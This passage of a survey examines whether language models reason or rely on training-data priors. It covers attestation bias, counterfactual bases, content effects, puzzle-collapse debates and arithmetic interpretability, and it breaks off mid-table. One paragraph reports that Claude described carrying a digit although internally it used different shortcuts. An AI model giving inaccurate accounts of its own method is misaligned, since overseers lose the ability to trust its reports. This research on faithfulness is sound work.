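Some tests use questions whose premises lead to one answer while the training text suggests another. Suppose a model is told that every bird has three legs and is asked how many legs a sparrow has. The correct answer is 3, though almost everything written about birds suggests 2. If the model answers 2, it has relied on its training more than on the premises, so in this case brittle reasoning and training-data bias are the same fault.

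The pattern of errors in such tests helps show why a model fails. A model that can't follow an argument should make varied mistakes, while one with a strong prior should keep giving the familiar answer.

### Familiar conclusions and common words

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked three now outdated models (LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B) whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected an "attestation bias", a tendency to accept a conclusion because it appears in the training text, whatever the premise.

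To isolate this bias, they kept each conclusion but replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that Bush is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. A "yes" on an altered pair is usually an error, since a manual check found that the conclusion still followed in only about one pair in ten. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. When a model had judged the conclusion true, it was more likely to wrongly accept the inference, by a factor of 1.9 for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM.

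They then changed the names but kept the logic. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the inference is still valid if Helsinki and apples replace India and rice. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, but only 66.5% with names that are rare in news text and 55.3% with names that are common there. Much of its original score apparently came from recognising facts.

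The second bias is a tendency to accept inferences from a rarer phrase to a more common one. This often gives the right answer, because general words are usually more common than specific ones. For example, anyone who sprints also runs, and "run" is more common than "sprint". To isolate this bias, McKenna and colleagues again used random premises and replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference when the premise used the rarer phrase.

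The attestation bias had a large effect on performance. "Google bought YouTube" implies "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse does not hold, even though both statements are familiar. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 when familiarity pointed to the right answer and 11 when it pointed to the wrong one. PaLM scored 79 and 32. When placeholders replaced the names, PaLM scored 58 and 47, so its memory had been interfering with some ability to draw inferences.

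LLaMA and PaLM had received no post-training, so their biases must have come from pretraining. Telling the models to ignore what they knew made little difference. A chatbot that answers from a company's handbook could make the same error by giving the rule most companies have instead of the one in the handbook.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the place to its right.

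In base 9, 27 + 45 is 73. In the right-hand column, 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 4 + 1 is 7. Someone who forgot the new rule and added in base 10 would write 72.

A model could fail at base-9 addition because it misinterprets "base 9" rather than because it can't add, so Wu and colleagues also asked for the number after a given one. In base 9, 30 comes after 28, so a model that answers 29 is not counting in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on both this check and addition when it was prompted to reason step by step.

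| Base | Next number | Addition, no worked examples | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91% | 57% | 87% |
| 16 | 100% | 74% | 89% |

GPT-4 usually interpreted the rule correctly but often failed to apply it. The difference in its performance between bases 8 and 9 fits the view that training data affects performance, because the sums are about equally hard but programmers often use base 8.

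With more examples, GPT-4's gap with base 10 closed in base 8 and shrank from 60 percentage points to about 12 in base 9, although Wu and colleagues thought that more examples were unlikely to close it. The 16 examples cannot have supplied the answers, because there are more than 5,000 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9. They must have helped GPT-4 use a method it already largely had.

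Other tasks gave similar results. The programming language Python numbers list items from 0. When Wu and colleagues described an otherwise identical language that numbers them from 1, GPT-4's success rate on problems where this matters fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. Some of the changed tasks may simply be harder than the originals. For example, naming a note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may require recalling the note in the usual key and then shifting it. Wu and colleagues expected people to cope with such changes given enough time, but did not test this.

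### Believable conclusions

Psychologists have long studied a similar weakness in people. Many people accept the argument "All students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays." The argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might not include any students. Far fewer people accept it when "are professors" replaces "write essays", because the conclusion sounds false. This is a content effect, an influence of subject matter on a judgement that should depend only on logical form.

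In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same new problems to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. Both groups judged syllogisms more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. The main error in both groups was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable.

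They also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you must turn over the D, which might not have a 3 behind it, and the 7, which might have a D behind it. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16.

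In the experiment, people as a whole did no better than chance on this task. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people, and they too did better with realistic rules.

The argument from systematicity holds that a model has not grasped a rule if irrelevant content affects how it applies that rule. By that standard, most people would have no grasp of logic either, because irrelevant content affects their reasoning too. But a model's errors still matter when people make the same ones. Someone who asks a model to check a contract wants to know what follows from the text, whether or not the conclusion sounds right.

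Similar scores also don't show that people and models reason in the same way. On the Wason task, models were less likely than people to choose the cards named in the rule, and more likely to choose a card that the rule doesn't cover. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may show content effects because they copied mistakes people make in writing, or because they learned that believable statements are usually true, which helps them predict text. If the second explanation is right, models would show the effects even if their training text contained no reasoning mistakes.

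Newer models show smaller effects when they write out their reasoning. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights on syllogisms of all 64 types. Their measure amounts to

content effect = accuracy where logic and plausibility agree − accuracy where they disagree

The content effect is a model's accuracy on syllogisms where validity and plausibility agree, minus its accuracy on those where they disagree. A model that judged only by plausibility would score 1. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it was right on about 99% of the syllogisms where the two agreed and 64% of those where they disagreed, a content effect of 0.35. With a chain of thought, its content effect fell to 0.10, and that of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, fell from 0.21 to 0.01.

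It is hard to say how much of this is due to reasoning training. A chain of thought also removed most of the content effect in Qwen2.5, which had no such training, and Qwen3 still showed a clear content effect when it answered immediately. In these two cases, writing out the steps seems to matter more than the training.

A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, also addressed this problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a test set of 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3 4B still had a high content effect, but became useful when it only had to translate the arguments into formal logic for a theorem prover. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that reducing each syllogism to its bare structure also made the effect substantially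 smaller. Both methods base the judgement on the argument's structure rather than its familiar words, much as the hybrid systems that Marcus and Kambhampati favour would.

### Sentence patterns tied to topics

A model can also associate a topic with a grammatical pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and Meta, describes a model that correctly answered "France" to the question "Where is Paris located?" The model gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same sequence of parts of speech.

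To study how this happens, Shaib and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. For example, statements about which country a place is in always had one grammatical form, and statements about a work's genre had another. The researchers trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on these sentences and then altered the prompts. The table gives the accuracy of the largest, which has 13 billion weights.

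| Words in the prompt | Topic's own pattern | Another topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with new grammar | 84% | 50% |

Using another topic's pattern more than halved the model's accuracy even though the meaning stayed the same, so the model had clearly come to rely on the pattern. Replacing key words with their opposites, which should have changed the answer, had almost no effect. But random words mostly stopped the model from giving the trained answer, so the Paris example is not typical of this experiment. The results are better evidence that models overlook a reversed meaning than that they answer nonsense.

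In the training data, the pattern always predicted the topic, which never happens in ordinary text, so Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models. They asked GPT-4o to judge whether messages were positive or negative after replacing words in the prompts with synonyms. It was right 69% of the time with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. However, they counted a pattern as familiar if GPT-4o had already answered correctly with it. A prompt that has just caused an error will probably cause another after a small change, whatever the reason, so part of this gap comes from the method. They did not test reasoning models.

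### Counting the legs that should be there

Models that take pictures as input can make the same kind of mistake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things, adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five leading models of the time to count. The models were always right on the unedited pictures, but their accuracy on the edited ones averaged 17% across seven kinds of picture and was only 2% for animals' legs. About 76% of their answers to the edited pictures matched common knowledge.

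An answer of 2 for the three-legged chicken could mean that the model failed to detect the extra leg, or that it detected the leg and still answered from memory. Vo and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation by training a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision component, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model. The classifier got the leg question right 95% of the time, so the information was available to the rest of the model. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered the models' accuracy by a further 2 to 6 percentage points.

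Memory doesn't fully explain these errors. Vo and colleagues also made grids of dots and tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern. The models could not have learned from training text what to expect in these grids, yet they counted the odd cell correctly only 22% of the time. Removing the backgrounds from all the pictures raised average accuracy to 38%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

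Reasoning helped less here than with syllogisms. The three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, scored 16% to 20%, and the other two models scored 14% and 17%. On some of the questions, as reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. The later GPT-5 and Grok-4 had similar problems. Telling models to double-check or to rely only on the picture made little difference.

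### Questions with an impossible premise

In the tests described so far, a model should accept a strange premise or picture and work from it. Golsefid tested the opposite skill in August 2026 by making school arithmetic problems unanswerable. In an invented example of an impossible premise, a baker works 30 hours every day and makes 4 loaves an hour, and the question is how many loaves the baker makes in a day. The prompt told the models to explain briefly what was wrong with such a question instead of inventing an answer.

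o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did this for only 7% to 8% of the questions with impossible premises. They usually did the arithmetic and gave a number (120 in the example). The small open model phi4-mini reached 47%, although it was the worst of the four at ordinary problems. All four are older models, and GPT-4o mini also judged the responses.

When a problem left out information the models needed, they pointed this out 92% to 95% of the time, so they were able to decline. A missing number stops the calculation, but a model can still calculate with an impossible premise such as a 30-hour day. The training text probably also makes models more likely to answer, since school problems nearly always have a numerical answer.

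The answer 120 follows from the premises, so these failures are weak evidence about whether models can reason. The models failed to check the premises against what they know, even though the prompt asked them to. Teaching models to trust the prompt over their memory would help with the three-legged chicken but could make this problem worse.

### A strong prior or an inability to reason

Reasoning before answering helped most when the premises were in the text and a rule determined the answer. It helped much less with edited pictures, perhaps because a model that misreads a picture reasons from the wrong count. When given impossible premises, o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model. These experiments don't include the leading models of late 2026, which may do much better, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on disguised planning problems.

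Lampinen and colleagues tested models on syllogisms made of nonsense words. Models have no expectations about such content, so these tests help distinguish a strong prior from an inability to reason. The PaLM models still told valid arguments from invalid ones fairly well, so their errors on ordinary syllogisms were probably due to the prior. GPT-3.5 tended to call every nonsense argument valid, so its errors on ordinary syllogisms may owe more to weak logic, or to a tendency to answer "valid", than to beliefs about the world.

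Another way to test whether a model can follow its premises is to weaken the influence of what it remembers and see whether it then answers correctly. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that their models represented "valid" and "true" in similar ways. When they adjusted the models' internal states to separate the two, the plausibility of an argument's content had less effect on the models' judgments of validity, and accuracy rose. This would not have worked if the models did not represent validity at all.

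A model can answer an altered version of a famous riddle by reasoning from the premises or by recalling the original answer. In one such riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them with him at a time, and he can't leave the goat alone with either of the others. He needs seven crossings. If the riddle is changed so that the boat can hold all three, he needs only one, but a model that relies on its memory of the riddle will still answer seven.

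To test whether memory causes the error, a researcher could also ask the model about a technician who moves three crates in a lift that holds all of them. A model that fails both versions probably can't solve the problem. If it solves the crate version but still answers seven for the farmer, the riddle's fame is causing the error. The researcher could then let the model reason for longer about the farmer version. If the errors disappeared, more reasoning would be enough to overcome the prior. If they remained, the model would need training on cases where a familiar question has an unfamiliar answer.

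## Do reasoning models break down on long problems?

When models got the short problems in the last two sections wrong, they had often misread them or given a remembered answer. On a long problem, a model can also know what to do at every step and still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets big enough. They saw this as a limit on the models' reasoning, while the first critics blamed the length of the answers.

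### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles that they could make bigger without changing the rules. The best known is Tower of Hanoi. Disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

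To free the largest of N disks, the player must first move the N − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg. The largest disk can then move, and the smaller ones have to go back on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest possible number of moves,

M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3 and three take 7. N disks take 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method is the same for any number of disks.

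In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. Blocks World is a block-stacking puzzle like the ones Kambhampati's group uses. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its conventional counterpart, V3. They also tested o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

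On small puzzles, the conventional models did about as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero. For Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models' chains of thought grew with the size of the puzzle, but then became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models were mostly far from their token limits. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

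In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might be facing "fundamental barriers".

### A reply with a mistake in it

The best-known reply came within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, made three objections.

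One proposed explanation for the failures was that the answers were too long to write out. When someone else reran the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a model wrote part of the solution and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A simulator would count that as a failure, even if the model could have continued.

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The boat in Apple's larger puzzles held three people, which is too few to get six or more pairs across. Apple still gave the models a zero on these puzzles.

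Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of asking for all 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. They could therefore produce the algorithm, but this is weak evidence that they could work it out on their own, because the program is a standard textbook exercise and probably appears many times in their training data.

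The first objection originally rested on the mistaken assumption that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a limit of 64,000 tokens would allow only six or seven disks, close to where the models collapsed. But the models wrote the list only once. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, so the limit should not matter much before 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen later corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggested that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

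### Replications and Apple's answers

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this at the Spanish National Research Council with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. Their moves were mostly legal but went back and forth without bringing them closer to a solution.

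The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini only on solvable puzzles, it reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a three-person boat.

This result makes sense given how the puzzles are solved. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly. No actor is separated from their agent, so the rule can't be broken. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings. With a boat for three, the pairs have to split up, and most orders of crossing break the rule. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

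In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested models on Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models collapsed even though no model reached the 30,000-token limit. Su and colleagues then let the conventional models make one move at a time in a simulator that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. This made the results worse, because the models kept returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. Each result comes from a single run, but the results agree with the Spanish finding that shorter answers alone don't prevent the collapse.

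Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version of their paper, which removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that the rest of their findings still held. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 100 of the 1,023 moves, long before they could run out of space. They also mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in only 11 moves, and made their first mistake as early as the fourth move.

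They also tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the errors. They set DeepSeek-R1 to always pick the most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed. With random choice it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles instead of none. Unlucky draws are therefore not the main cause, but small errors could still accumulate, because a model whose most probable token is wrong will make that mistake without any randomness.

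These answers ruled out the output limit as an explanation. However, the 11-move failure seems to have been specific to the models Apple tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles using two-person boats, which can be solved with at most three pairs.

### One error in a thousand moves

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing n moves without an error is pⁿ. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, so at 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect solution is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

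| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A model with 99% accuracy per move would therefore seem to collapse between five and ten disks, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, faulted Apple's researchers for not comparing their results with such a baseline.

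But the baseline doesn't fit Apple's results very well. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40, which suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate a model would solve only 46% of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Its error rate evidently rose with the size of the puzzle.

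Accumulated errors can't explain the 11-move failure, since a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve that puzzle 90% of the time. The models had trouble finding the right moves in that puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit the data view. But a puzzle with 100 pairs is presumably rarer still, and Gemini did better on it than on one with four. The difficulty of the search seems to matter more here than how often the puzzle appears in the training data.

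### Knowing a plan and carrying it out

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that the models in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests failed at execution rather than planning. Their first moves were right, so by this argument they must have had the right plan. That would explain why giving them the algorithm didn't help.

To measure execution alone, they designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If its accuracy per step stayed at p, the number of steps it could complete with a 50% chance of success would be

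H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement of less than one percentage point can therefore make a task ten times as long feasible, even though it would hardly show on a test of short questions.

In practice the models did worse than the formula predicted. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but when it had to answer immediately, its chance of an error-free run fell below half within 15 turns. To test whether the model's earlier mistakes were causing new ones, Sinha and colleagues replaced its previous answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, it was somewhat less accurate than at the start.

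They call the effect of past errors "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes from next-token prediction. A text that contains wrong sums is more likely to continue with another, and pretraining rewards a model for continuing the pattern. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected. Self-conditioning might also explain the loops that Su and colleagues saw, since their models received the full history of their own moves. But it can't explain a model's first mistake, and one mistake was enough to fail Apple's test.

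Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while R1 managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The task was very simple, but these September 2025 results are evidence against a fixed limit on the length of reasoning.

Marcus's standard is reliability on problems of any size, so execution failures still count against a model, and none of these models meets the standard. But in these failures the models had a procedure and lost track of the current step, which more training or outside help may well fix.

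### River Crossing with a Python interpreter

Letting a model run code can help. Khan and colleagues at Pfizer gave o4-mini several River Crossing puzzles without tools. It failed on all but the simplest and sometimes answered that a solvable puzzle was impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and the conventional model GPT-4o solved puzzles with up to five pairs by searching through the possible crossings.

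The two models differed on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which is too big for that kind of search. GPT-4o thought of a plausible but faulty strategy, used Python to produce a full list of moves and gave that list as its answer. o4-mini also began with a faulty strategy, but it simulated the plan, found the error and switched to moving whole pairs, which worked.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would defeat the purpose of the test, like a calculator in an exam on doing integrals by hand. This is a fair defence of their experiment, since a program for Tower of Hanoi is easy to recall. It is less convincing for the puzzle with 20 pairs, where both models had Python and only one noticed that its plan was wrong. However, Khan and colleagues describe only a few conversations, so this example illustrates what tools can do but provides little evidence of how often they help.

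### A million moves without an error

In November 2025 a system called MAKER solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built it from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and describe it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In each call, the prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns one move and the new position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history so that old text can't interfere with the model's answer.

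MAKER then corrects errors by voting. It asks for the same move several times and accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and otherwise always goes to the same wrong move, which is the worst case. Any series of votes that elects the wrong move has k more wrong votes than right ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a series that elects the right move and is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as probable. So

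P(right move wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that is 99.9% accurate on each move has less than a one in 10⁴⁵⁵ chance of getting just over a million moves right. Requiring the winning answer for each move to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as MAKER did, raises it to about 99.9%. Each vote added to the required lead makes choosing a wrong move about 1,000 times less likely. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a thousand times as long needs a lead of one more vote.

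The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model made the same mistake on a particular position most of the time, voting would select that mistake. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, repeated errors on the same move were more common than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce repeated errors, MAKER discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model made many more errors when its answers were long.

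MAKER broke the puzzle into small steps and also supplied the algorithm. Small steps alone were not enough for Gemini in the Spanish experiment, nor was the algorithm alone enough for the models Apple tested. Even before voting, MAKER's error rate was about one in 1,000 moves and hardly changed as the number of disks grew. This suggests that bigger puzzles don't make individual moves harder, and that models fail because they have to work out the strategy or keep track of the position over a long text. The three experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

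MAKER shows that a language model can execute a very long plan, but people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. A conventional program would solve this puzzle almost instantly. The method will be most useful for tasks that no simple program can do, but those tasks are harder to divide into steps, and it's harder to tell whether two answers agree.

### Why models slow down on hard problems

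Apple's finding that models think less near the point of collapse remains poorly explained. A theory from September 2026 deals with the opposite tendency, to think longer as problems get harder. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied small models that repeatedly update an internal state until it settles on an answer, without writing a chain of thought. On hard Sudokus and mazes, the state often lingered near an answer that was almost right, such as a grid with a repeated digit or a path to a dead end. A tiny change in the starting state could make the model take far longer to finish.

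Lai and colleagues conclude that such slowdowns are inevitable in modern AI models. That goes beyond their evidence, because they did not run these experiments on large language models with a written chain of thought. Their theory also fits puzzles that require search, like River Crossing, better than it fits Tower of Hanoi, where someone who knows the rule never has to try an alternative.

Some people think the shorter chains of thought show that models recognise a hopeless task and give up. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) makes it less likely that they do so in advance. In its experiments, models took exams of 5 to 20 questions on a limited token budget. They spent more tokens on harder questions, but this link weakened as the budget tightened, and difficulty had little effect on which question they tried first. The models seemed to react to difficulty only once they were working on a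 question.

### Long chains of logic in 2026

Newer models can follow much longer chains of reasoning. According to *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 "in front of" and "behind" relations at medium or high reasoning effort. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that even some open models with 20 to 27 billion weights made no errors on logic chains of length 128, although a smaller model's accuracy fell to 70%. The test used only 20 trials per model at that length.

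On problems with 2,048 relations, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94% right in their original form, but only 65% when the same problems were presented in a different but equivalent form. It had not run out of tokens. If the model works through the relations one by one, a difference in accuracy of less than a tenth of a percentage point per relation would produce this gap. Long problems can therefore magnify a sensitivity to wording that would be too small to notice in short ones.

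Apple correctly observed that the reasoning models of mid-2025 collapsed on Tower of Hanoi at a size well within their output limits, and other groups found the same. But the evidence for a fundamental barrier was weak even then, and later results are strong evidence against any barrier near the sizes Apple tested. Apple's River Crossing results for six or more pairs were invalid.

Newer models still fail in a related way when a long problem also requires searching for a proof. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) asked models whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. At every proof length, half of the statements did. When proofs took more than ten steps, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered that the statement was unprovable, and by 16 to 18 steps they gave this answer most of the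 time. Their chains of thought also stopped getting longer, even though the proofs continued to. Qwen3.5 models kept writing more but often ran out of tokens before answering.

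## What do a model's internal workings and written reasoning show?

Suppose two programs both answer 158 to 226 − 68. One subtracts column by column, as taught in school. The other combines three partial clues: the answer lies between 150 and 180, ends in 8, and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three. With enough such clues, the second program could match the first on every subtraction problem with numbers up to 1,000, and no test of their answers in that range would tell them apart. Testing larger numbers might, but a wrong answer there could also come from losing track of a long calculation. Researchers have therefore examined models' internal workings and altered their written reasoning.

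### Reading, replacing and removing

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often 30 or more. Each layer produces a vector, which is a list of numbers, for the token, and the next layer takes that vector as input. The numbers a model computes along the way are called its activations.

Researchers can test what information an intermediate layer contains by training a simple classifier on its vectors, as Vo and colleagues did with the three-legged chicken. They can also apply the model's final step to an intermediate layer to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there, a method called the logit lens. These methods show that a layer contains some information, but later layers may not use it.

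Two other methods test whether the model uses the information it contains. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. In ablation, the researcher switches off a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and checks which answers go wrong.

### Arithmetic from many small shortcuts

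In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used these methods on Llama 3 8B and three other open models. The models had to answer short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" immediately. By replacing activations with those from unrelated problems such as "21 + 17 =", the researchers found a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. The answer could first be read from the activations about halfway through the layers. In each later layer, about 200 neurons (individual units), or 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough to produce it.

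Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns, though they accepted fairly loose matches. One neuron, for example, was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more probable. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still got many of these problems right because neurons for other patterns also made the correct answer more probable.

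They call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. In Pythia-6.9B, whose intermediate versions are public, the heuristics already produced most of the right answers in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. Further pretraining added more heuristics but did not replace them with a better method.

None of these models was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and all of them read a number such as 226 as one token. A model that never receives the separate digits can hardly subtract column by column, so a model that reads digits one at a time might work differently, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge.

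Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a neater division of work in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. Suppose the estimate narrows the sum to a number from 88 to 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer is 95. This works for any sum if the estimate always gives ten consecutive numbers that include the answer. Two shortcuts can therefore combine into a correct general method, so heuristics and rules are less distinct than the debate suggests.

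When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had to develop its own method of adding. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

The same research found real intermediate steps in another task. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only stored the answer to the whole question would not have responded this way. However, Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

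### How a vector can hold a sentence

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for rule-like structure. McCoy also led *Embers of Autoregression*, which attributes many failures to the training data.

Suppose a network represents each word as a vector, such as (1, 2) for "cats" and (3, 1) for "dogs". If it represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. To tell them apart, the network has to connect each word (the filler) with its position in the structure (the role).

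One solution dates from 1987. It gives each role a vector too, say (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. Adding the grids for all the pairs represents the sentence. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

| Sentence | First column | Second column |
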